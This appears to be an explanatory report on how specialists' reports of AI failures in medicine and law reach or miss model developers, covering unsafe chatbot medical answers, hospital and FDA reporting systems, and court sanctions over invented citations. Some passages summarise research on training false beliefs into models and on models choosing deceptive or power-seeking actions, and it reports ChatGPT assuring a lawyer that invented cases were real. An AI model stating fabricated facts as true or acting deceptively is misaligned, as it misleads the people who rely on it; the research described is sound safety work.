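# How failure reports from specialist fields reach or miss AI developers

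## What is a failure report, and how could it change a model?

A failure report is any record, from a journal article to a web form, of an AI system giving a wrong or harmful result. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, programs that learn from enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next and can then answer questions on almost any subject. Many of those questions call for specialist knowledge, as when patients ask about symptoms or lawyers ask for precedents. Doctors, judges and psychiatrists keep finding answers that are wrong by the standards of their own field, and some of them write failure reports.

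Only a few companies can retrain the most widely used models, and most of the people who do that work are engineers. A report that a doctor writes for other doctors may never reach them. An engineer who does receive it still has to work out which part of a very large system to change.

### Flaws, incidents and the people involved

*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a design for a shared reporting system, defines a *flaw* as a set of conditions or behaviours that allows someone or something to violate a written or implied policy on the safety, security or other undesirable effects of an AI system. This is its broadest term, because a flaw can exist before any harm has occurred and without anyone's bad intent. An *incident* is an event that has resulted in harm, loss or a breach of policy. A *hazard* is a set of conditions that may lead to an incident. *Vulnerability* has almost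 the same definition as hazard and differs mainly in who uses the word. Safety engineers speak of hazards, while security professionals speak of vulnerabilities and usually mean flaws that an attacker could exploit.

The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, which explains how that intergovernmental body counts AI harms in the news, separates incidents from hazards by whether harm occurred. An event is an incident if an AI system led, directly or indirectly, to injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment. It is a hazard if the system could plausibly have led to such harm. A chatbot that tells parents to give a newborn water has a flaw. Its advice is a hazard, and there is an incident if a parent follows it and the baby falls ill. No attacker is involved in either case, so a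 channel that accepts only vulnerabilities would not accept the report.

An engineer can often fix an ordinary software bug by finding and rewriting the faulty lines of code, but a chatbot's wrong answer about a dose doesn't come from any particular line. Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025) adds that many AI flaws are discovered only when millions of people are using the system, and that they are often "transferable", meaning that models trained on similar data tend to share them. A specialist's finding about one chatbot may therefore concern several companies.

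The developer is the organisation that trains a model and can change it. The deployer, such as a hospital or law firm, uses the model. The EU's AI Act makes a similar but not identical distinction. According to Germany's Bundesnetzagentur (the federal network regulator), a *provider* under the Act develops an AI system or a general-purpose model (one built for many tasks rather than one profession), or has one developed, and offers it under its own name. A start-up that sells a symptom checker built on another company's model would count as a provider, although it may have no means of retraining that model. The specialist is the person who can tell that an answer is wrong, and often works for the deployer or a university, with no channel for reaching the developer.

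### What a specialist's report looks like

*Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (Draelos, Afreen and colleagues, 2025) describes a red-teaming exercise, the security term for a deliberate search for failures. The team assembled 222 questions of the kind patients type into a search engine, such as "How do I get rid of my headache?", covering internal medicine, women's health and paediatrics. Two team members collected 888 answers by putting each question, with no further instructions, to the public versions of four chatbots: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash, GPT-4o and Llama (mostly version 3.1).

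Fifteen doctors who had not taken part in the collection then rated the answers. For each question, one doctor read all four answers in random order, without knowing which chatbot had written each one. The doctor rated an answer acceptable if it met the standard of a board-certified physician's written reply. Otherwise, the doctor rated it problematic and tagged the reasons. "Unsafe" meant that a patient or carer who acted on some part of the answer could come to harm.

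The doctors judged 21.6% of Claude's answers problematic, 27.5% of Gemini's, 31.5% of GPT-4o's and 43.2% of Llama's. Unsafe answers ranged from 5.0% for Claude (roughly 11 of 222) to 13.5% for GPT-4o (roughly 30 of 222). Several chatbots, answering several different questions, recommended giving infants water, which can fatally upset the balance of salts in a baby's blood. Gemini approved feeding a baby milk expressed from a breast affected by herpes. The most common problem was that the chatbots answered without first asking about age, pregnancy or other illnesses, as a doctor would have.

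Only one doctor rated each answer, so any single verdict is one doctor's opinion. The comparison between chatbots is more reliable, because the same doctor judged all four replies to a question. No patient was involved, so the study documents hazards rather than incidents. It also has no comparable figure for how often doctors themselves give unsafe written advice. The percentages are now out of date. The team collected nearly all the answers between September and December 2024. OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT in August 2025, and newer models have superseded the other three as well.

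For each answer, Draelos and colleagues recorded the question, the reply, the doctor's verdict and any comments, and they planned to release the whole set. This detail keeps its value because a developer could put the same questions to a current model. Few people who come across a bad answer at work leave such a detailed record.

### From the pharmacy to the developer

In an invented example, a hospital pharmacist asks a chatbot for the dose of an antibiotic for a child who weighs 10 kilograms. The guideline, also invented, gives 40 milligrams per kilogram per day, split into two doses, so each dose should be 200 milligrams. The chatbot answers 400 milligrams twice a day because it has mistaken the daily total for a single dose. Real AI tools also make mistakes with children's prescriptions. *Evaluating the Performance of AI Large Language Models* compared four tools on 60 paediatric prescriptions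 and found that their accuracy in detecting medication errors ranged from 53.3% to 93.3%. All four tools were right in both of the study's languages on only 23 prescriptions.

Someone has to notice a failure before it can be reported. The pharmacist notices because she knows the drug, but a parent at home might not. Draelos and colleagues suspect that the worst cases often go uncounted, because hardly anyone searches the patient's chat history after a catastrophe.

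Then she has to record it, but she has already corrected the dose, the child is fine, and there is a queue. If she does write something down, it may be "AI gave wrong dose", without the exact question and answer others would need to repeat the test.

A record in the hospital's own safety system stays there unless someone sends it on, and she may not know where to send it. Shayne Longpre told Stanford HAI that people usually either email the developer quietly about a flaw, and the report disappears, or broadcast the flaw on social media.

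When a report arrives, the recipient decides whether it is in scope, how serious it is and who should handle it (security teams call this triage). Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know the model, its version, the location and how the user reached the model, whether through a website, another company's product or a direct programming connection. Most of the 12 reporting systems the researchers surveyed have a structured field only for the model's name. Our pharmacist may know only the name on the hospital's screen. When an employee repeats her question, the chatbot may well get it right, because the same model can reason through and word an answer differently each time.

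Next, engineers have to decide what fault to correct. The error may be limited to this drug, or it may be a confusion between daily and single doses that affects any drug whose guideline gives a daily total. In the second case, correcting the model on one antibiotic leaves the confusion in place for the other drugs.

Finally, someone has to confirm the fix by testing the model on the original question, on related questions and, ideally, in real use. OpenAI checked a 2025 change to ChatGPT's mental-health answers in live traffic, in automated tests and through independent clinicians. These results may no longer hold after the model is updated. Draelos and colleagues point out that models can lose abilities as well as gain them, and that doctors cannot repeat a manual study with every update.

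Losses at these steps compound. Suppose pharmacists notice 1,000 wrong doses and half of the reports get through each of the five later steps. Then 500 reach a record, 250 reach a developer, 125 survive sorting, about 62 lead to action and about 31, or 3.1%, end in a confirmed fix. With these invented rates, perfecting any one step would only double the share that ends in a fix, to about 6%. If one step passed only 1% of reports, no more than 1% could end in a fix, however good the other steps were.

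The calculation is too pessimistic in one respect, because a developer needs only one good report of each fault. If each report has a 3.1% chance of getting through, there are about even odds that at least one of 22 independent reports of the same wrong dose will do so. But the reports are unlikely to be independent. For example, if a form has no category for a wrong dose, all 22 reports fail for the same reason.

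### Where a developer can act

The quickest thing to change is the usage policy, the rules on what people may do with the product. In October 2025 OpenAI barred people from using its tools for tailored advice that requires a licence, such as medical or legal advice, unless a licensed professional was appropriately involved. The law firm Baker Donelson told clients that the tools would still answer such questions. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* describes such terms as a way to move responsibility to users. A policy might affect who is responsible for the pharmacist's 400 milligrams, but it wouldn't change the number. A new rule can still help indirectly by giving testers something new to look for, since Anthropic tests its models against its usage policy, according to its *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025).

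Developers can use product instructions and filters to address a failure without retraining the model. A system prompt is a standing set of instructions that the model receives before every conversation. A classifier is a smaller program that scans conversations for a particular kind of content. During the 2024 US election, Anthropic worked with the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research group, to find out where Claude might give outdated voting information. It then added a banner that sent users to a current source, without updating Claude's own knowledge of the election. Similarly, a developer could instruct a chatbot to ask for a child's weight, or show a warning whenever a dose comes up. However, a filter that recognises the topic cannot supply the correct dose, and a banner on the developer's own site does not appear when a hospital reaches the model by another route.

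A model may also easily abandon facts supplied by instruction. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, gave models false facts through carefully written prompts. The models used these facts in related tasks but often dropped them when challenged. A true correction may last better because it fits the rest of what the model has learned.

Developers address habits, such as failing to ask about age or pregnancy, in post-training. In this later stage, they shape the model's behaviour with examples, ratings and rewards, sometimes scored against rubrics written by specialists. Anthropic says that when its staff flag a problem, they can update the reward model, which scores answers during training, or adjust the system prompt. In a post on users' well-being, Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately in 86% of extended test conversations about suicide and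 self-harm, compared with 56% for the older Opus 4.1. The company ran these tests without the system prompt, so the gain came from the model itself, though many things changed between the two versions.

Post-training has side effects. In another test, Anthropic measured how often models changed course in older conversations where Claude may have been flattering the user. The small Haiku 4.5 did so 37% of the time and Opus 4.5 only 10%. Anthropic had trained Haiku to push back more, and found that the pushback could feel excessive. A chatbot would have a similar drawback if it questioned every parent at length before saying anything about a fever.

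A test set lets a developer see a failure before release and check afterwards whether a fix worked, though it doesn't correct the model directly. It may be the most natural use for a specialist's report. Anthropic has built one from troubled conversations that users sent in through its feedback button. A new model has to take over partway through each conversation and recover. But a test catches only the failures its writers thought of. Draelos and colleagues make this complaint about HealthBench, OpenAI's medical benchmark, which penalises unsafe advice only where a clinician has listed that advice for that specific question.

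Direct questions can also mislead as a test, because a model's decisions may not match its answers. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, trained eight open models on false statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin". In a game, each model then answered seven yes-or-no questions about groups of cities, and a fixed rule turned the answers into a choice of capital. The models favoured the false capital at least 95.8% of the time in direct tests, but the rule selected it in only 2.7% to 21.3% of rounds. Some facts that passed the direct test were still accompanied by wrong choices in the game, and further training on the truth restored the correct answer but not the decisions that depended on it. The models were small and mid-sized and the game was artificial, but a model might similarly state the right dose per kilogram and still write the wrong one into a treatment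 plan.

The remaining route is the pretraining data, the text from which a model first learns. Published papers can end up in it, but there are good reasons to doubt that describing a failure in a journal will correct it in the next model. Pretraining teaches a model to predict text, and a paper about chatbots that recommend water for infants is itself an example of text in which they do so. Such a paper is also heavily outnumbered by other texts. Draelos and colleagues note that outdated advice is more plentiful than current advice and that models can favour whatever is most common. Slocum and colleagues cite evidence that frequency can settle conflicts between claims, but also evidence that models lean towards sources that look trustworthy, which would help a journal article. In their own experiments, deep changes to what a model treats as true came from training on 40,000 varied documents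 about a single fact.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) report the closest experiment on descriptions of bad behaviour. They trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and asked them to choose between a safe and an unsafe action in scenarios about topics such as deception and power-seeking. The ordinary model chose the unsafe action 45% of the time. Adding training documents about AI systems that misbehave raised this to 51%, while adding documents about AI systems that behave well in the same situations cut it to 9%. The evidence for the harmful effect is weaker than the evidence for the benefit. The harmful effect did not appear on questions for which the team had written no documents, and after post-training the model trained on accounts of misbehaviour did better than the ordinary one, possibly because post-training could then target the behaviour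 more easily. The benefit of good examples persisted in both cases.

These percentages concern power-seeking and should not be applied to drug doses. Still, the experiment suggests that training on many varied documents in which someone works out a small child's dose correctly might help the pharmacist. Tice and colleagues used about 2,800 documents for each scenario. A paper reporting that a chatbot got the dose wrong is one document, and it contains the wrong figure as well as the right one.

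## Where do hospitals and courts record AI failures, and who sees the records?

Hospitals record medication errors, falls and faulty equipment, and staff have to fit AI failures into those categories. Courts have no reporting system for AI, but when a lawyer cites a case that a chatbot invented, the judge often responds in a public order. Neither hospitals nor judges normally send these records to the company that trained the model.

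### The Veterans Affairs review

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) runs a national health service for veterans. In October 2025 its independent watchdog, the Office of Inspector General (OIG), began to examine how the service used generative AI. Inspectors interviewed health and technology leaders, read policies, internal messages and minutes, and searched the department's safety reports. In January 2026, VA OIG's *Review of VHA's Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gave an early warning that the health service had no formal mechanism to identify, track or resolve the risks of generative AI, and so had no feedback loop that could make the tools safer. The full report, VA OIG's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026), followed in June.

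Staff could use two general-purpose chat tools with patient information: VA GPT, which the department created, and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat. A doctor pastes in clinical details with an instruction and can copy the answer into the patient's record. The department couldn't measure how often this happened, so the inspectors looked at an app in which staff shared their favourite prompts. Of the 135 prompts there, 79 were clinical: 56 for writing notes, 17 for summarising care and six for other purposes. The prompts show that staff were using general chat tools for clinical work, but enthusiasts chose to share them, so the proportions may not match everyday use.

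The inspectors cited a study of AI-written clinical notes that found invented content at a rate of 1.5%. Reviewers judged 44% of the inventions serious enough to affect diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected. The inspectors searched the department's Joint Patient Safety Reporting system, which receives about 180,000 submissions a year, for any mention of AI and found none. If errors occurred at anything like the rate in the study, some should have appeared there.

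If AI had played a part in one in every 10,000 reports, a single year's reports would include 18 such cases. The more likely explanation for the empty search is that nobody had written "AI" in the reports. The system's list of causes had no entry for it, and a safety manager may file an event under what happened to the patient. The department also had no label for notes written with AI, so an investigator couldn't find them later.

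The department applied stricter rules to its Ambient AI Scribe, then in a pilot, which listens to a consultation and drafts the note. It classed the scribe as "high-impact", which triggered testing before release, an impact assessment, continued monitoring, staff training and a way for users to give feedback. The chat tools got none of these safeguards, although most of the clinical prompts asked them to do similar work. VA leaders compared the chat tools to search engines and stressed the user's responsibility. They could also cite a White House memorandum that told agencies to remove unnecessary bureaucracy. The inspectors replied that a chat tool writes something new, unlike a search engine, which finds existing pages. The inspectors' argument is stronger here, because an invented allergy in a patient's record does the same damage whichever product wrote it.

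The inspectors recommended that the health service define which clinical uses of the chat tools are allowed, consider extending the scribe's safeguards to them, and bring AI risks into its existing safety programmes, with training for staff. The Under Secretary for Health agreed "in principle" with the first recommendation and agreed with the other two. He set a target of April 2027 for all three, which the VA OIG's summary page lists as open.

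The patient safety centre had already asked in 2025 for an AI entry in the reporting system's list of causes, but the system is shared with the military's Defense Health Agency and no decision followed. After the January memorandum, the centre planned to add an AI category in an upcoming update and teach staff to use it.

A new category would let the department count AI failures, but wouldn't by itself get reports of them to Microsoft. Under its action plan, the department sends progress reports to its own committees and leaders. The plan has no step for reporting individual failures to the companies behind the models.

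### What other hospital records contain

Pennsylvania's statewide reporting system has a similar gap. The Patient Safety Authority, which runs the system, searched a limited sample of reports for ones involving AI and described the results in *Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Patient Safety Events* (2025). In most of the reports it found, AI had caught or predicted the problem, for example by spotting something on a scan that a person had missed. Very few described AI as a cause. In one kind of case, the software misread an image. In another, a new program for a monitoring device sent staff so many notifications that they were late to notice an urgent finding.

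The agency isn't reassured by the small number, because its analysts can miss an AI failure if the reporter leaves out both "AI" and the product's name. Some reporters don't know that their software uses AI. The agency now asks hospitals to write "AI" in the description and to name the software or device. These details would help a developer find reports about its product, but the request doesn't include the version.

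People report more when asked directly. ECRI, an American non-profit that investigates problems with medical technology, surveyed 124 people, mostly leaders in quality, safety, risk or compliance. Over the past year, 31% had come across an AI output they believed was wrong or misleading, 34% had not, and 35% were unsure. Nine percent, or about 11 people, said an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care. The survey is small and nobody checked the errors, but it suggests that many people responsible for safety don't know whether they have come across AI errors. In Healthcare Innovation's *Merging AI Risk Management Into Patient Safety Reporting*, Raj Ratwani of MedStar Health, which evaluates AI scribes, described multiple errors in each patient encounter. Doctors presumably correct most of those without filing a safety report.

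ECRI now accepts reports of AI errors through its free, confidential reporting network. Its experts investigate each report and tell the sender what they found. When they identify a safety risk, they issue a hazard report to manufacturers, hospitals and regulators. This may be the most direct voluntary way for a report from an American hospital ward to reach a product's maker, but that maker could be a hospital-software company that didn't train the model.

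Harm from chatbots that patients use at home can end up in ordinary medical notes. *Real-world safety and harms from patient-facing LLMs* (Reiter) describes a Danish study by Olsen and colleagues that searched psychiatric notes from September 2022 to June 2025, from a population of about 1.5 million, for mentions of chatbots. The study found 38 patients, less than 0.1% of the total, whose chatbot use had caused harm, for instance by reinforcing delusions or mania. Doctors had recorded these cases, but it took a research project to collect them. The search would have missed patients who never mentioned using a chatbot.

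Even a report that mentions AI may leave out what a developer needs. Mui, Sittig and colleagues (2026), in *AI Morbidity and Mortality*, point out that ordinary safety reports aren't designed to preserve the input, output or model version. They propose adapting the morbidity and mortality conference, a meeting in which surgeons review a bad outcome without assigning blame. The clinician would record the prompt, the AI's answer, the answer that would have been safe, and the evidence for that safe answer. An investigator would add the model version, logs and setting where possible. Reviewers would classify the case by what exposed the weakness, how the error arose, how it affected care and what should change.

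One of the framework's five illustrative cases resembles the pharmacist's. An AI tool recommends an antibiotic for a child's ear infection without calculating a dose from the child's weight. The proposed remedies include a required weight-based calculation, a check that the dose is in range and a display of the milligrams per kilogram. A hospital or its software supplier could add all of these without changing the model. That would help the hospital's patients, but the model may go on making the same mistake elsewhere. The framework does include "vendor escalation", or taking the problem to the supplier, as a possible action.

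Two clinicians classified all five cases and agreed on all 20 judgements. Both had helped write the framework and the cases were illustrations, so the result doesn't show that staff in a busy hospital would agree as consistently. The reviews also wouldn't cover patients who consult a consumer chatbot on their own.

Accreditation could push more hospitals to keep such records. The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI published guidance in September 2025. One of its seven core elements, as the VA OIG summarises it, is voluntary, blinded reporting of AI-related safety events. Hospitals might report more readily if nobody can identify them. But if an anonymous report omits the prompt, the developer may have no one to ask for it.

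### Device reports and the MAUDE database

American law requires hospitals to tell manufacturers about some medical device failures. *Mandatory Reporting Requirements*, from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), sets out the duties. If a device may have contributed to a death, the hospital has ten working days to inform both the FDA and the manufacturer. For a serious injury, it informs the manufacturer, or the FDA if it doesn't know who the manufacturer is. The manufacturer then has 30 calendar days to report a death or serious injury to the FDA, or five working days if it must act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to the public.

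Manufacturers, unlike hospitals, must also report malfunctions that would be likely to cause death or serious injury if they happened again. So if the pharmacist's chatbot were a device, and she caught the 400-milligram dose in time, her hospital would not have to report the error. If she told the manufacturer, it would have to assess her message as a complaint and decide whether it had to report the error to the FDA. This is close to the feedback route she lacked, but it depends on her choosing to contact the manufacturer.

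The FDA receives over two million device reports a year, according to FDA's *Medical Device Reporting (MDR)*, and makes reports public in a database called MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience). In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) linked 943 MAUDE reports from 2010 to 2023 to a set of 823 AI devices. Two products, a system for identifying microbes and a glucose monitor, accounted for 594 of the reports, or 63%. Their manufacturers may simply be more diligent about reporting, so the counts don't show that these are the worst products. The database also doesn't record how often people use each device, so nobody can calculate a failure rate from it.

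The reports also lacked detail. None gave the location of the event, and 73% didn't show whether the reporter was a health professional, compared with 43% of reports on devices in general. Two reports recorded deaths, but in both the accompanying text indicated that the device hadn't caused the death. An event reported as an injury and attributed to a heart-scan analysis turned out to be a human analyst's mistake.

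Handley, Krevat and colleagues had the same difficulty in *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports* (2024). They read 429 reports about AI devices and judged 108 of them, about a quarter, to be potentially related to AI. Another 148 didn't contain enough information to tell. When the cause can be identified, it is often outside the model. In an analysis of 266 reports described in Macquarie University's *AI enabled medical devices raise safety concerns*, 82% involved problems acquiring the data the AI needed, and only 11% involved the device itself, including its algorithms.

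Most AI medical devices have no failure reports. In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) searched for 903 devices in MAUDE and in safety notices from 18 European countries, up to August 2024. They found MAUDE reports for 52 devices and nothing in either source for 826. A lack of reports doesn't show that a device worked well. Of the 43 devices that had been recalled, 22 were among the 826, so the team found no record of them in the two places where an outsider would look for early warnings. The team matched records by product and manufacturer names and probably missed some.

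Babic and colleagues identify a deeper problem with reporting one event at a time, which is that some failures show only across many cases. Suppose an AI device gives a patient an 80% chance of having a disease, and the patient turns out to be healthy. That result alone can't be called a malfunction, because the device allowed a 20% chance that the patient was healthy. If it gives 80% to each of 100 patients and only 30 are ill, the device is miscalibrated, but no individual doctor has seen anything worth reporting. A chatbot's wrong dose is easier to report because a pharmacist can check it against a guideline. But a chatbot that plays down chest pain slightly more often in women than in men would be as hard to report as the miscalibrated device.

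### Should a health chatbot count as a device?

These duties don't usually apply to general-purpose chatbots. After the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI in August 2026, MedTech Dive reported that commercial chatbots fall outside the agency's purview. By then, the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, but none that used generative AI. Reiter notes that many countries legally require reports of harm from drugs and devices, but that no comparable duty covered chatbots when he wrote. Some newer laws do require reports about AI, mostly for rare and very severe events. Chatbot makers treat what users tell them as commercially sensitive and don't share it.

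American law defines a medical device partly by whether it is "intended for use" in diagnosing, curing, treating or preventing disease. In January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which lets people upload their health records and ask about test results. OpenAI states that the product isn't intended for diagnosis or treatment. Quincy Martin and Alex Peile reject that defence in *Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices*, published by the Petrie-Flom Center, a health-law centre at Harvard. They argue that the FDA may consider a product's design and what the company knows about its use, as well as its marketing. OpenAI knows that people bring it their symptoms, so they argue that diagnosis is part of the intended use unless OpenAI designs the product to stop people from seeking one. In their view, one such function may be enough to bring the product under the FDA's authority.

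The argument is weakest where it moves from knowing about a use to intending it. Search engines also receive many questions about symptoms, and a rule based on knowledge alone might make them medical devices too. Martin and Peile would answer that a chatbot tailors its reply to the user's own records, which a list of links doesn't do. That distinction is reasonable, and much the same as the one the VA's inspectors drew, but it supports regulating ChatGPT Health more clearly than regulating every chatbot that will discuss symptoms.

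Business groups want the boundary of what counts as a medical device to stay where it is. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) asks the FDA not to apply the word "device" to tools outside the legal definition, including certain kinds of software. It adds that badly judged rules could delay useful products and discourage investment. The Chamber has an interest in where the boundary falls, because its members include companies that build AI models. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that groups representing doctors and hospitals have asked the FDA to make technology companies responsible for the safety of generative AI devices. These groups say that the makers are best equipped to evaluate the tools, but they also have an interest, because the change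 would take some of the responsibility off their own members.

The FDA has not yet set formal policy on generative AI-enabled medical devices. *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the FDA page that introduces the August paper, describes the paper as a basis for discussion, not draft guidance. The law firm Covington notes in *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) that the paper gives no test for which generative AI functions count as devices, and that formal policy could take months or years. Reuter (2026) reports in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* that hundreds of comments had arrived by early November.

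If ChatGPT Health became a medical device, OpenAI would be both its manufacturer and the developer of its model. OpenAI would have to keep complaint files and report serious injuries, and hospitals would have to report such injuries to it. If a start-up built a symptom checker on OpenAI's model, the start-up would be the manufacturer and would receive the injury reports. Covington notes that the FDA wants manufacturers to evaluate the finished device, not the underlying model. Under another proposal, model developers could voluntarily give the FDA confidential files about their models, which manufacturers could refer to in their device applications. This wouldn't give OpenAI access to the start-up's injury reports, so the two companies might need a contract that requires the start-up to share them.

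### From an invented case to a court order

An AI failure in court is easier to follow because each side checks the other's work and the documents are mostly public. The best-known example is *Mata v. Avianca*, a federal case in New York. Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, saying a metal serving cart had struck his knee on a flight. Avianca asked the court to dismiss the claim as filed too late. On 1 March 2023, Mata's lawyers filed a reply citing several helpful precedents, which one of the lawyers, Steven Schwartz, had found with ChatGPT.

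Two weeks later Avianca's lawyers told the court that they couldn't find most of the cases. Judge Kevin Castel ordered Mata's lawyers to produce copies. Schwartz went back to ChatGPT, which supplied text that looked like judicial opinions, and his colleague Peter LoDuca filed it in April. In May the judge wrote that six of the cases appeared to be bogus and ordered the lawyers to explain themselves. Schwartz then told the court what he had done and attached screenshots in which he asked ChatGPT whether one of the cases was real and it said yes. On 22 June Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. He also ordered them to write to their client and to each judge named as an author of the false opinions.

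OpenAI wasn't a party to the case, and the court didn't include it among the people to be informed. The court record is still better than most hospital reports because it includes the false citations, the dates and part of the conversation. Judge Castel's order named ChatGPT but not the underlying model. ChatGPT offered both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 by the time the lawyers filed the false opinions in April.

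Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, collects such decisions from around the world in his AI Hallucination Cases database. He includes cases in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. By early November 2025 he had listed just over 500 and was adding several a day. More people were using AI for legal work, many of them without a lawyer, and judges and opponents had learned what to look for, so the growth doesn't mean that models were inventing cases more often. The database also misses any false citation that nobody noticed or that the judge didn't mention.

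Charlotin's table has a column for the AI tool, but many entries there say only "implied" or "unidentified". The court usually needs to know whether the citation is false and who signed the filing, and neither requires identifying the tool. Even when the tools are named, the record may not show which one made the error. In *Lacey v. State Farm*, a California insurance case, lawyers admitted in 2025 that they had used CoCounsel, Westlaw Precision and Google Gemini to prepare an outline. About nine of the 27 citations in the resulting brief were wrong in some way, and at least two of the cited authorities didn't exist. The special master, a lawyer handling disputes for the court, imposed costs of about $31,000. A Google engineer reading the decision wouldn't be able to tell whether Gemini had made any of the mistakes.

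### The Stanford tests and the vendors' replies

Court decisions show that models invent cases, but not how often. In *Large Legal Fictions*, Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024) at Stanford and Yale tested general-purpose models on random American federal cases, using questions to which the researchers already knew the answers. The questions ranged from easy ones, such as which court had decided a case, to harder ones, such as what its central holding was. The models gave false answers between 58% (GPT-4) and 88% (Llama 2) of the time. They did better on prominent cases than on obscure ones from lower courts, and they often accepted a false premise in the question. These rates are for models from 2023, but a developer could rerun the test on a newer model. A developer can't rerun a failure described in a court order that doesn't include the prompt.

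Legal publishers have tried to prevent false answers with tools that first search a database of real law and then ask a language model to answer from what they find. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested three of these tools and GPT-4 with 202 legal questions and checked the answers by hand. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it was wrong about the law or cited a source that didn't support it. All three tools did better than GPT-4, which hallucinated 43% of the time, but Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI still hallucinated about 17% of the time and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research 33%.

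The vendors responded to the study, as they probably did to few of the reports in hospital systems. The first version, in May 2024, covered only one Thomson Reuters product, Ask Practical Law AI. The company, which also owns Westlaw, objected that this was the wrong product for such questions. The researchers answered that they had asked for access to the Westlaw tool and been refused. Thomson Reuters then gave them access, and the Westlaw tool did worse than Ask Practical Law AI. Mike Dahn, who led Westlaw's product management, wrote that the company's own tests showed about 90% accuracy on the kinds of questions its customers asked. LexisNexis said that its promise of "hallucination-free" citations referred to the links to real documents and didn't mean that every answer would be perfect.

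Dahn's figure and the study's could both be right, since the researchers had made some of their questions difficult on purpose and Dahn was describing ordinary use. LexisNexis's defence is accurate, but a link to a real case doesn't help much if the case doesn't support the claim it is cited for. Both companies had built their tools on language models from other developers, so the study alerted the vendors, but any lesson about the models still had to reach those developers.

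### Does a sanction give the developer notice?

In American federal courts, many of these sanctions are based on Rule 11, which lets a judge penalise the lawyers, firms or parties responsible for a filing but gives the judge no reason to write to a software company. Some judges have made sure more people see their orders, though still within the profession. In *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), a federal judge in Alabama thought that fines weren't deterring people. She removed three lawyers from the case over false citations from ChatGPT, referred them to the state bar and ordered them to show her decision to their clients, to opposing lawyers and to the judges in their other cases.

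The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 (2024) tells lawyers to understand the limits of generative AI, check its output as far as the task requires and protect clients' confidences, but it doesn't tell them to report errors to the vendor. The duty of confidentiality may even discourage such reports, because a useful one would include the prompt, which may describe the client's affairs. Under the association's model rules, a lawyer who knows of another lawyer's serious misconduct must normally report it to the disciplinary authority, but no similar rule covers a chatbot's mistakes.

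Developers read the news. After *Mata*, everyone at OpenAI must have known that ChatGPT invented cases, and repeated sanctions may add commercial pressure to fix the problem. But developers learn little from each further order if it doesn't show what the lawyer asked, which model answered or whether the model could search the web. In one unusual case, Anthropic learned of a failure because it was the defendant. Music publishers were suing it over copyright in 2025 when its own lawyers admitted that Claude, which they had used to format a citation, had given a real article the wrong title and authors.

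The main differences between the records are these:

| Record | Who must report | Who receives it | Does it identify the model and version? |
|---|---|---|---|
| VA safety report | No duty specific to AI at the time of the review | The department's safety staff | The inspectors found no mention of AI |
| FDA device report | Manufacturers and importers; hospitals for deaths and serious injuries | The manufacturer, the FDA or both; reports appear in MAUDE | It identifies the device, but not necessarily the AI model inside it |
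| Court order on false citations | Nobody has to tell the developer; lawyers must answer the judge | The parties and the public | Sometimes the product, rarely the version |
| Charlotin's database | Nobody | The public | The product, if the court or a party named it |

Medicine has stronger reporting duties than law, but they cover devices and serious harm, so they miss most errors by general-purpose chatbots. Lawyers and courts have no duty to inform a developer, but court records are easier to find, and an outsider can check a false citation in minutes without seeing anyone's medical history. Courts could also collect the missing details more easily than hospitals could. A judge who orders a lawyer to explain a false citation could, in the same order, ask for the name of the model and the relevant part of the conversation, with the client's details removed.

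## Do published studies arrive while the models they tested are still in use?

Developers can learn much more about a failure from a journal article than from a court order or a hospital safety report, but the article takes longer to appear. Most papers that test chatbots are now published after the developer has released a newer model. People may still be using the older model, for instance through hospital software built on it. Researchers who study the delay have measured how old the tested models are and whether they have successors, which is easier than finding out who still uses them.

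### How the lag has grown

*The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif, 2026) covers 11,628 records from PubMed, an index of medical research, dated January 2023 to June 2026. Papers per quarter rose from 52 to 2,346. Only 296 records, or 2.5%, were randomised trials or other studies designed to show what happens when people use a model in care.

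Evaluation lag is the time between a model's release and the publication of a study that tests it. Bin Tareaf and colleagues measured it in quarters, using the newest model named in each paper's title or abstract. If a paper from the second quarter of 2026 names a model last updated in the first quarter of 2025, the lag is five quarters. The mean lag rose from 1.33 quarters (about four months) at the start of 2023 to 6.08 quarters (about eighteen months) in mid-2026.

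Some of this rise was inevitable. ChatGPT came out in late November 2022, so papers from early 2023 could hardly have tested an old chatbot. The lag also grows if researchers keep testing models that no longer get updates, because those models keep getting older. The team therefore calculated what the lag would have been if researchers had never changed their mix of models.

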